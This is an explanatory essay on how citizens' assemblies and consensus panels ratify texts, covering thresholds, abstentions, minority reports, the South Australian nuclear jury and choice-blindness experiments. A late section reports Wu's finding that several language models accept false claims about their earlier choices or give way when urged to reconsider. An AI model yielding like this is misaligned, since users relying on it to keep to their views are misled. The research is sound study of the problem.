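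Neither convention counted members who did not vote at all. At the 2025 convention, abstaining therefore hurt a proposal as much as voting against it, but staying out of the vote did not. The proposal for a public parenting service failed with 65.6%, which corresponds to 80 votes for, 20 against and 22 abstentions. Four-fifths of the members who took a side supported it. If one of the 22 had not voted at all instead of pressing "abstain", the proposal would have passed with 80 of 121 votes, or 66.1%.

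According to the overseers' report, published by CESE, the treatment of abstentions and the required percentages confused some members, who wondered how to vote strategically. The organisers' explanations did not always help.

There is still a good argument for counting abstentions. Someone who has doubts about a proposal but doesn't want to oppose her colleagues may well abstain, and leaving her out makes the group look more convinced than it is.

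One proposal by the climate convention's members passed only because the denominator excluded blank votes. It would have added a sentence to the preamble of the French constitution saying that reconciling people's rights and freedoms must not compromise the preservation of the environment. The results published by the Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2020) list 111 voters, 95 valid yes-or-no votes and 58% in favour, which works out at about 55 yes votes, 40 no votes and 16 blank ones. The amendment therefore had the support of just under half of those who voted, and about 35% of those who could have. Members later voted by 76% to put it to a referendum, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for support for the amendment itself.

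The rules also allowed a threshold of 65% if fewer than 100 members took part. If 12 of the 16 members who cast blank votes had stayed away, turnout would have been 99, and the same 55 yes votes and 40 no votes could have meant defeat.

### How a higher bar changes the draft

A higher threshold also affects what the drafter writes. In the earlier example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, 101 members are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the fallback is 0, and the drafter wants the most drastic text that will pass. A text at 68 gets the votes of everyone from 34 up.

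| Threshold | Votes needed | Most drastic text that passes | Compared with the median member's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 51 | 100 | 50 points more drastic |
| 66% | 67 | 68 | 18 points more drastic |
| 75% | 76 | 50 | The same |
| 80% | 81 | 40 | 10 points milder |
| 85% | 86 | 30 | 20 points milder |

Raising the bar from a simple majority to 66% greatly restrains this drafter. At 85%, though, the assembly cannot adopt the median member's preferred text, because a text at 50 wins only 75% of the vote. The most it can adopt is 30, although members would choose 50 over 30 by 60 votes to 40. (The 75% bar leads exactly to the median here only because of the invented numbers.)

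A high endorsement threshold restrains only a drafter who wants to move further from the fallback than members do, so a drafter who wants almost no change can meet it easily. A convener who hopes for a report that calls for little change therefore has a reason to set a very high threshold, and can present it as a safeguard.

A better fallback limits the drafter under a simple majority, but it can make a high threshold too restrictive. If rejection would leave the group at 30 instead of 0, a text at 50 gets only 61 votes and fails to reach 66%, and no text above 38 can pass.

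Some evidence suggests that officials write proposals with the threshold in mind. Schoenholzer, Biasi and Lafortune study American school districts that need voters' approval to borrow money for buildings. Ten states require a supermajority. Their model, in which districts tailor each proposal to the share of votes it needs, draws on more than 10,000 referendums. They checked it against what happened after California lowered its requirement in 2001.

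Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, consider a governing party that may soon lose power and wants to borrow for its own priorities first. They find that parliament should need more than a simple majority to suspend a limit on spending. How much more depends on factors such as how flexible the limit is, so their model does not support a single figure for every vote.

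### What a large majority can miss

A drafter who cannot reach 85% with a clear text can make it vaguer instead of milder. Suppose 18 of the council's forty residents want to lower the voting age and 22 do not. A statement in favour of lowering it would get 45%. A statement that "young people should have a stronger voice in elections" might get 100%, because supporters would take it to mean votes at 16 and opponents would take it to mean better politics lessons. The residents would still disagree about what the council should do, and no threshold would reveal this.

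Thresholds offer some protection against omissions. If the draft leaves out the politics lessons that nine of the forty residents asked for, and all nine vote against it, it gets at most 77.5% and fails an 80% test. But each of the nine would have to consider the omission serious enough to reject the whole statement. If only two residents had made the omitted point, their votes alone could not block the statement.

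An endorsement threshold cannot detect questions that the convener left out. The governance committee of the 2025 convention decided that members would not consider children under three, because it regarded their needs as distinct. This was a reasonable way to narrow a very broad subject, but the overseers report that some members were still questioning the committee's right to make that decision at the end of the convention. The adopted proposals' approval ratings, which run as high as 95%, do not measure whether members accepted the limit.

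### Support in every group

An overall threshold can also hide a split between groups. Suppose six of the council's 40 residents are under 20, and all six reject a statement against lowering the voting age. If the other 34 approve it, the statement gets 85% approval, enough for the 2025 convention's highest category, without the support of anyone the policy would soon affect.

The council could also require approval from at least half of each age group. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders similarly reported the agreement in whichever group liked a statement least. That figure was 84% even for the demand to end the occupation.

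In their case, the conflict made it fairly obvious which groups mattered. On the voting age, the council could divide residents by age, income, neighbourhood or whether they have children, and its choice would determine who gets a veto. If it chose age, four young residents could block a text that the other 36 wanted. The nine who asked for politics lessons might be spread across every age group, and then the rule would not protect them.

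Small groups also give erratic results, since one person in a group of six can change the result by 17 percentage points. Researchers face this problem in Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts rates statements over several rounds, usually anonymously, and sees a summary of the panel's answers after each round. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, warn that the largest group on a panel can bias the overall result. They cite advice to analyse groups separately if each has 15 to 20 members. A citizens' assembly of 150 could include a few groups that large, but the council's forty residents could hardly form more than two.

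### Ratings and yes-or-no votes

A yes-or-no vote gives a reluctant "yes" the same weight as an enthusiastic one. In September 2025, members of the convention on children's time rated 13 ideas from 1 to 5 by priority. According to CESE's final report, later school starts came seventh, with an average of about 3.9. In November, the proposal for later starts got 95.1% approval, the highest of any proposal. Members may have become keener by then, but it seems at least as likely that nearly everyone liked the idea and fewer people thought it urgent. A minister deciding what to do first would learn more from the September ratings.

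An approval percentage based on ratings depends on which ratings count as approval. Suppose forty residents rate a statement from 1 to 5, where 5 means "strongly agree". Ten give it a 5, twenty a 4, six a 3 and four a 1. The statement has 75% approval if the council counts both 4 and 5, but 25% if it counts only 5.

The length of the rating scale also affects the result. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement.

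The advantage of ratings is that they can reveal strong opposition. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly. If the six young residents, who are 15% of the group, all strongly disagreed with the council's statement, it would fail this test even with the other 85% in favour. The test would protect them without anyone having to decide beforehand that age was the important division. But people who knew the rule could exaggerate their opposition, and three residents alone could not block the statement however strongly they disagreed.

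### Where 75% and 80% come from

The 80% rule in some citizens' juries, small assemblies of usually 30 to 40 people, comes from practical experience rather than calculation. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a guide from the Australian research foundation newDemocracy, recommends it to move people away from two-sided contests. In a jury of 40, a faction of 21 could win a majority vote without listening to anyone else, but it would need 11 more people to reach 80%. The guide adds that juries rarely need to vote and often decide unanimously, so the rule may matter mainly for how members talk to each other. In evidence to the parliament of Victoria, Australia, newDemocracy pointed to court juries, in which 11 of 12 members must generally agree. That is nearly 92%, so the comparison supports a high threshold but doesn't explain why it should be 80%.

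Health researchers often choose a consensus threshold because other researchers have used it. Most of the 287 Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed defined consensus as a percentage of agreement, usually 70%, 75% or 80%, with a median of 75%. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* used 75% because an earlier review had found it to be the median. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a plan for a Norwegian study of nursing staff, uses 80% because it is the strictest of the three common figures. Following custom makes it harder to pick a convenient number, but it does not show that a statement with 75% agreement is more reliable than one with 70%.

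The choice of threshold can greatly affect the results. *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining* (Grant, Booth and Khodyakov, 2018) applied 25 published definitions of consensus to existing Delphi data. The share of items that reached consensus ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on the definition, according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025). A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the answers could therefore report almost no consensus or a considerable amount from the same panel.

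It is hard to know how often this happens. Of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 36% reported defining consensus in advance, 3% reported defining it afterwards, and 61% did not report either. Many of that 61% probably did set the threshold first, since earlier reviews collected in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found that between 43% and 89% of studies had. But readers often cannot tell whether a particular study did.

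Consensus can also grow because people leave. Suppose 28 of 40 panellists (70%) agree with a statement. If six opponents and two supporters drop out before the last round, agreement rises to 26 of 32 (81%), although nobody has changed their mind. In the Delphi studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first. The problem was smaller at the 2025 convention, where only about ten members left, three of them because they disagreed with the process.

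Support in the 2025 vote on the public parenting service was 80% if abstentions are ignored, 65.6% if they are included, and 60% if all 133 members are counted. A convener free to choose the rule after the vote could have reported any of these figures, but the governance committee had fixed its rule ten days earlier. CESE also published the number of votes for, against and abstaining on each proposal, so readers can calculate the result with another denominator.

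## Minority reports and recorded dissent

The vote counts CESE published show how many members had doubts about each proposal, but not what the doubts were. A minority report, a dissenting text published alongside the ratified one, can supply the reasons.

A recorded dissent also shows readers what the ratified text left out. If nine of the council's forty residents want better politics lessons before the voting age changes, and the statement omits this, a short dissent lets readers see it. The Habermas Machine instead gave minorities more weight in a single blended statement, which doesn't show how many people disagreed.

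Recorded dissent gives members an option between approval and rejection. One of the nine can vote for a statement she mostly supports and still put her objection on record.

### Two French rules

The Convention citoyenne pour le climat planned for members to write their own minority opinions. Under its voting rules, an opinion needed at least three supporters and had to draw on arguments the minority had made during the debate on the proposals. The organisers would print each opinion with the objective it concerned, and give the voting figures for every objective.

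Three members were 2% of the convention. A member needed 20 supporters to get an amendment considered, and excluding a legal version took 15 members of a thematic group, so members could explain an objection much more easily than they could act on it. This seems right, because an amendment, unlike a minority opinion, changes everyone's text. Limiting minority opinions to arguments already made is harder to defend. It protects the majority from surprises, but it could exclude a member who first noticed a problem in the final draft.

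The convention on children's time would include dissent only for proposals with between 66% and 85% support. According to the CESE minutes of 29 October 2025, members could submit their disagreements after the vote, and the facilitators would group and condense them into one paragraph for each proposal. Members would see the paragraphs at the last session but would not vote separately on including them. Proposals with less than 66% support would go into an annex for transparency.

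| | Climate convention | Convention on children's time |
|---|---|---|
| When dissent appears | When three members support it | When a proposal gets 66% to 85% |
| Who writes it | Members, with help if they want it | Facilitators, from members' contributions |
| When members write or submit it | At the final session | After the vote on proposals |

With 122 members voting, a proposal needed 104 yes votes to reach 85%, so up to 18 members could oppose it or abstain and have no space in the report to explain why. The proposal for later school starts had 95.1% support, with three members voting against it and three abstaining. Under the climate convention's rule, three of these six would have been enough to publish an opinion.

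The 85% threshold also rewards strategic voting. Suppose 104 of the 122 members favour a proposal, and one of them wants the report to mention the proposal's cost to rural families. If she votes yes, the proposal passes with no reservation attached. If she abstains, support falls to 84.4%, the proposal still passes, and she can submit her point.

### Who writes the dissent and who checks it

The facilitators of the 2025 convention wrote most of the report, so the same team drafted the proposals and the objections to them. Even a careful summary could omit members' reasons for objecting. Some members might have opposed the proposal to do homework mainly at school because they wanted no work at home at all, and others because they wanted parents to see what their children were learning. A paragraph reporting that "members disagreed about the balance between home and school" would cover both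 groups, but it would not tell a minister what either wanted. Having a language model write the summary would not obviously help, since AI summaries tend to cover minority opinions less well than others.

A separate vote by the whole convention would have been a poor check, because the majority could have used it to soften criticism of its own proposals. The members whose objections such a paragraph condenses are best placed to approve it. They could complain when they saw it at the last session, but the committee's decisions that day gave them no way to insist on a correction. The facilitators could have asked these members to approve the paragraph and printed their original words if they refused.

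Under the climate convention's rule, dissenters wrote the text themselves, so they could check it. They also had more work to do, since a member had to find two allies and write a readable text during the busiest session, although she could ask the amendments office for help. Someone who writes badly or dislikes open conflict may be better off with the 2025 system, as long as the facilitators summarise her views fairly.

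### When AI relays the dissent

An AI system could make objecting easier by passing on a member's dissent without naming her. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in South Korea. They formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and assigned the roles at random. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount.

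The groups had 20 minutes of online chat to decide whom to promote to team leader and another 20 to decide which contractor to hire. Lee and colleagues gave the seniors instructions that favoured the safe option and the juniors instructions that favoured a bolder one. Each group made one decision without AI and the other with one of two AI systems, both built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view every eight messages, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which only the junior knew was possible. The AI paraphrased these messages and posted them as its own among its other counterarguments, so that the seniors would not know that anyone in the group had objected.

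Lee and colleagues expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer, but it had the opposite effect. These are the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | No AI | AI argues for itself | AI also relays the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

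Juniors with the private channel also felt less influential. They typed more than the others, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

The interviews suggest why the channel backfired. Seniors often ignored the AI because it was an AI. A junior lost nothing when they ignored the AI's own arguments, which could still make her feel that she was not the only one who disagreed. But when they ignored a message she had sent through the AI, she knew they had dismissed her opinion, and she could not defend it without revealing that it was hers. One junior also complained that the AI had made his idea sound too formal. Others found it hard to follow the discussion while deciding what to send and waiting for the AI's next turn.

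Neither system gave juniors much power over the result. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference, and one junior said that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well decide without the AI.

Only 12 juniors used each system, each for a single decision, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The study also differs from a citizens' assembly, where members are formally equal and a published dissent is meant for outside readers as well as the group. The finding most relevant to assemblies is that people can feel worse when someone else rewrites their objection and nobody responds. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview, edit and approve the wording, and having every member reply briefly to a counterargument before the group decides.

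### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In 2016, the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could store nuclear waste from other countries. A royal commission had recommended pursuing a disposal facility. The jury's 328 randomly selected residents met for six days over three weekends (Carson 2017, *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*). Carson was research director of newDemocracy, the foundation that designed the jury.

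Most of the jurors rejected the idea. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, they questioned a facility's safety, cost and economic case in their majority report, said they did not trust the government's ability to run one, and emphasised Indigenous communities' strong objections. Other jurors wrote a minority report calling for more economic modelling before a final decision. They asked whether opponents of the facility were over-represented on the jury, and objected to the majority speaking for Indigenous communities. InDaily's *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list* (2016), a critic's attack on the verdict, attributes the minority report to 30% of the jurors, or about 100 people.

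These jurors used their report to criticise the process, which they could not have done by voting no. They wrote that every economics speaker "clearly had a negative view of the industry". Someone who read only the majority's conclusions would have had little reason to suspect this. A ratification vote is worst at catching steering that happens before drafting begins, and this minority report revealed a possible case of it.

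The complaint about witnesses had some basis. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who testified to the jury, explains in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016) that the jurors chose the witnesses themselves. They had a booklet with short biographies of 160 people, and late on the second day the organisers put another 40 names on a wall without biographies. Each juror had five stickers to distribute. The organisers later added speakers to improve the balance. Even so, by Manning's account, an economist who had worked with the royal commission got 12 minutes, while economists on the other side got more than 100. Manning was not a neutral observer, since he wanted the state to keep investigating the proposal. Most jurors may also simply have wanted to hear from critics after a long official report in favour.

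The charge of biased recruitment is harder to assess. Manning suspects that people who loathe nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson replies that the organisers selected jurors to match the population's demographics, and that about 5% held strong views, much as she would expect in the wider community. But she also reports that a faction emerged in the later stages, whose members put red dots on their name tags to mean "no". The organisers noted some 30 comments about feeling intimidated by this group.

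A minority report is valuable in such a setting because people can write what they would hesitate to say to a room full of red dots. But people may also face pressure while drafting it. According to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), the board that oversaw the consultation noted concern, in its remarks on the minority report, that some jurors had put pressure on others "during the writing of this report". "This report" could mean either the minority report or the main one.

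Nine days after receiving the jury's report, the state's premier acknowledged in parliament that the jury clearly opposed the proposal "in its current form" (Weatherill, 2016, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*). This wording allowed for a revised proposal, although the jurors had been asked whether any circumstances would be acceptable. He contrasted their verdict with a survey of 4,000 South Australians, in which 43% supported pursuing a facility and 37% opposed it. He proposed a referendum if the opposition party restored its support, and said that a local Aboriginal community would have a veto over any facility on its land.

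Weatherill drew on the majority's arguments to justify these steps, saying that the public should decide because the jurors did not trust the government. He did not mention the minority report, although his decision to keep the discussion open was closer to what the minority had asked for. Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, newDemocracy's founder, accused the government of having "stopped listening" and suggested that if there had to be a referendum, the government should at least print the jury's findings on the ballot paper (InDaily, *Citizens' jury designer says Govt has "stopped listening"*, 2016).

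### Arguments against publishing dissent

A convener who dislikes a result could use a minority report to discount it. The South Australian case supports this worry only in part. Outside critics did cite the minority report against the verdict, but the premier relied on a survey, which he could have done even if the minority had published nothing. Even without a minority report, a convener can point to the number of "no" votes. Publishing the reasons behind those votes at least lets readers judge the reasons.

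A more serious problem is that readers may not be able to tell how many people support a dissent. At the climate convention, an opinion with three supporters could appear beside an objective that nearly everyone else had approved, and a journalist looking for a conflict might present the two sides as equal in size. The rules set a minimum number of supporters but did not require the report to give the actual number. Including it would be an easy improvement.

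Dissent can also be recorded where nobody reads it. Under the committee's rule, the 2025 convention's proposal for a public parenting service, which fell one vote short, belonged in the annex with proposals that most members had opposed. An annex at least lets readers find out that members considered an idea and rejected it, but an objection to an adopted proposal is most useful beside that proposal. A jury in Sydney put its dissent inside the recommendation itself, so anyone who quoted the whole recommendation would quote the minority too. Eco-Business' *Citizens' jury puts nuclear on the table* quotes the jury's unanimous agreement that the state should not dismiss nuclear power, followed by a sentence giving the view of the 10% who wanted to start deploying it immediately.

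The most difficult objection is that a majority may stop listening once dissenters have somewhere else to put their views. Telling the nine residents to write a minority report is easier than finding room for politics lessons in the statement. A separate text also makes it easier to abandon newDemocracy's aim, which Carson describes as having everyone leave with a sense of ownership over the whole report. Carson concedes that the nuclear jury did not achieve this.

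On the other hand, a group that must agree on a single text may do so by making it vague. A majority that wants to look united also has a reason to address reasonable objections before they are published. Whether it can do so depends largely on when objections are collected. At the 2025 convention, members submitted their disagreements after the vote on the proposals, too late to affect anyone's vote. If the facilitators had collected objections a session earlier, members could have answered them or amended the proposals, and the report could have included only the objections that remained.

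## Why people endorse statements and answers that are not their own

A member can vote against a text, amend it or write a dissent only if she notices that it differs from what she thinks. Psychologists have tested this ability by secretly changing people's answers and asking them to explain the changed versions. Many people don't object, and some argue for the opposite of what they wrote minutes earlier. Researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice that a recorded choice or answer has been swapped.

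### Reversed answers on a clipboard

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

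The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing reversed versions of the statements. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance now appeared to have given an 8 to permitting it.

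Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter summed up each one ("so you do agree that...") to rule out misunderstandings. Some participants said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But participants let just over half of the reversals stand, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. The count of noticed reversals was generous, because it included those where the participant claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong.

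Three raters who judged the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. At least some of these participants had opinions, because the average unnoticed reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants caught reversals more often when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either endpoint of the scale.

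A similar trick worked on voters late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people to mark their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the left and right coalitions, then rate 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. The copy changed an average of 6.8 answers. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected only 22% of those they explained.

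The experimenter and the participant then counted together how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants the total favoured the wrong coalition, and all of them accepted it as their own. This step most closely resembles ratification. The count was open and correct, but it used answers the participants had not given. Similarly, a member might approve a group statement because it follows from a list of "what participants told us", even if the list is wrong.

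When participants marked their voting intention again, their marks had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in a control group. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% went from a clear preference to undecided. Hall and colleagues' headline figure, that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, is weaker evidence of a shift because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The researchers also revealed the trick straight afterwards, so the experiment could not measure how long the shift would have lasted.

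About half of the participants whose intention did not change mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before, which gave them something besides the questionnaire to judge the result by.

### Argentina and the United States

Argentine voters also accepted altered answers, but this did not change how they meant to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential run-off (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). The participants caught 40% of the alterations they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate switched, even after seeing a total that favoured the opponent.

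The researchers then ran an online version that 3,106 people completed. For 2,472 of them, the researchers moved two answers just across the midpoint of the scale and asked whether the person wanted to change them. The other 634 saw only their real answers. Participants let 55% of the altered answers stand. At the end, the researchers told participants that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Voting intentions changed for 5% of people with altered answers and 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

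This was a weaker test of persuasion than the Swedish one, because participants could not see how the supposed algorithm had produced its result. But the Buenos Aires participants saw a count, and it did not change their decision either. They mostly explained that they had strong feelings against the other candidate or that the questions had not covered what mattered to them. A person can evidently accept a wrong record of her views on several policies without changing the decision those views are supposed to support.

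Online participants were also less sure of the altered answers they let stand, with an average confidence of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, although some participants may have been conscious of it. A convener could ask members how sure they are that a text reflects their view, since they may express some doubts there that they don't express in the vote.

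Which changes people noticed also depended on their politics. Government supporters were better at noticing changes to their answers on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at noticing changes on corruption. Assembly members may likewise notice a change to their central demand more readily than a change to a side issue.

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) altered people's answers more as a mediator looking for common ground might. Shortly before the 2016 election, they asked Americans to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness and experience, then secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle. In New York, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% gave reasons for their supposedly "open-minded" results. In an online version,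 participants corrected 41%.

Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The online instructions told people to review their answers because the order of questions can influence how people respond. People can also blame a wrong answer on a screen on faulty software, whereas ink on paper does not normally change. The online participants did not have to defend the altered answers aloud, and the election was closer. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The easiest one for a convener to copy is telling members to look for mistakes.

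The alterations did not affect how people rated the candidates overall in either experiment. Strandberg and colleagues also point out that "open-minded" is a compliment, and that people might have rejected a label such as "wishy-washy". Drafters of group statements can flatter too, for instance by calling a compromise "balanced".

### Noticing and keeping quiet

In the original choice blindness experiment (2005), people chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the photograph they had rejected. They objected to only 13% of the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that people in such experiments often notice the swap and say nothing. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a screen, swapped eight of each person's 30 choices, and later asked which ones had been wrong.

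With colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had let pass. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Across both experiments, they identified 65.5% of such swaps. Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they objected.

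Some participants kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, nine had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. People became more likely to object as the number of swaps increased.

The study used pictures, so its results may not hold for opinions, and participants who learn about the swaps afterwards may infer which choices were swapped. Grassi and colleagues also accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Still, the results make it much harder to conclude from choice blindness that people don't know their own minds.

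A member may vote yes because she missed a change, or because she saw it and assumed there was a reason. The vote doesn't distinguish between the two, but a member who missed the change needs something to compare the draft with, while one who kept quiet needs an easy way to speak up, such as a direct question about whether the draft changes or leaves out anything she said.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness with AI-written text. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Their written reasons are more revealing:

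| What the reasons referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the wrong text only about a fifth of the time. More often, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice or would have fitted almost anything. Wu acknowledges that some may have noticed the wrong text without objecting, but argues that this makes no difference to a system that collects only the recorded choice, which is all a ratification vote collects.

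The rate would probably be lower than 91% in most ratification votes. These workers had no stake in the texts, and the page that asked for their reasons showed only one response, so they had nothing to compare it with. Many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary, since the choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time and guessing would match about 50%. Wu also used AI models to judge whether participants had objected and to sort their reasons, with a manual check of the sorting.

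Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, most of them now well out of date. When Wu calmly told the models that they had preferred the other response, nine of them almost never accepted the false claim, as long as their original reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 52% of the time instead of 1.5%. Most models also gave way when Wu named their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider. On services such as Habermolt, where AI agents approve texts for their users, an agent should therefore have its user's original words in its context, though even then it may yield to a convener who argues.

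Accepting an altered answer can also change what a person later remembers. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants later tried to recall their original answers. When they had accepted an altered answer, their recollection had moved towards the altered version in 68% of cases. For unaltered answers, their recollection differed from the original in 19% of cases. A group member who waits a week to object to a draft may by then remember agreeing with it, unless she has kept a copy of what she wrote.

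### Saying yes by default

People may also approve a text without thinking much about what it says. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers measure it by asking half of a sample whether they agree with a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and asking the other half whether they agree with its opposite. If the wording had no effect, the share agreeing with the claim would match the share disagreeing with its opposite.

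In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) asked two American online panels questions worded in opposite directions in August 2025. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points on a high-quality panel and about 12 on a poorer one, which they believe had more careless and dishonest respondents. If both wordings inflate agreement equally, using only one overstates agreement by half the gap.

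Agreeing by default can decide a vote near a threshold. Suppose 24 of the council's 40 residents (60%) favour a statement, eight oppose it and eight are undecided. Six of the undecided agree by default with whatever the ballot proposes, and the other two vote no.

| Question on the ballot | Yes | No | Apparent support for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the group adopt this statement? | 30 | 10 | 75% |
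| Should the group reject this statement? | 14 | 26 | 65% |

With a 66% threshold, the statement passes if the council asks whether to adopt it and fails if the council asks whether to reject it, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The invented ten-point gap lies between the gaps on the two real panels.

Letting undecided members abstain would make them visible but might not get rid of acquiescence. On the better panel, the effect of wording was strongest when people could answer "Not sure". Cruz and colleagues generally prefer to show people both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true. A convener could similarly ask members to choose between "this statement is ready to publish in our name" and "this statement needs more work".

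The survey questions were about political facts and rumours, which many people can only guess at. Members who have spent six days on energy policy know far more about their own recommendations, so acquiescence should affect them less. Acquiescence may matter more where members vote on another subgroup's work, as many did at the French convention on children's time. But some of those votes may reflect well-founded trust in colleagues rather than a habit of agreeing, and a vote count cannot distinguish the two.

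### The pull of the first draft

Anchoring is the pull of an initial value on later judgments. It arises because people do not adjust far enough from that value. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes the classic experiment, which used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although the number was unrelated to the UN.

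Anchors can also affect views on policy. In *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs*, Lergetporer, Werner and Zeidler (2025) asked a representative sample of German adults to estimate government spending in areas such as education, defence and social security. They randomly varied the information they gave about one area. This changed people's estimates for related areas and partly shifted their policy preferences, but it did not change how they ranked the areas by spending. A first draft might similarly pull the amounts, ages and deadlines that members accept towards its own without changing their sense of priorities. This is a guess, because the experiment used figures rather than drafts.

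A simple calculation shows what anchoring could do to a critique round. Suppose that positions run from 0 to 100, the group's own view is at 50, and each round of criticism closes only half the distance between the draft and that view:

new draft = old draft + ½ × (50 − old draft)

A first draft at 80 moves to 65 after one round, and a first draft at 20 moves to 35. The same group could ratify either 65 or 35, depending on where the drafter started. A second round would bring the drafts to 57.5 and 42.5, so more rounds help if the group's own view stays at 50. But if reading the draft also changes members' opinions, as reading a common statement seems to have done in the Habermas Machine experiments, the members may settle closer to the first draft and be satisfied with it.

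Participants in those experiments wrote down their opinions before they saw any draft, which gave them a starting point of their own. Writing first cannot remove an anchor in the question itself. If a council asks about lowering the voting age to 16, for example, few residents are likely to answer that it should be 17. A convener could test how much the first draft matters by giving two similar groups different drafts and seeing whether the groups' criticism makes the texts more alike.

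### From a swapped answer to a group draft

None of these experiments altered a text that a group was about to ratify. A member reading a group draft knows that other people helped to shape it and expects it to differ from her own opinion, so she has less reason than the Swedish participants to defend it as her own. But if a sentence looks wrong, she can assume that it came from one of the other thirty-nine residents, much as the Swedish participants blamed a slip of the pen. The experiments more closely match texts that express one person's view, such as the opinions that Habermolt's agents write or an AI draft that someone edits and submits as her own.

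Members usually have more time than people who must explain an answer on the spot. Some have worked on the text for months, but their final reading may be rushed, as it was at the convention on children's time.

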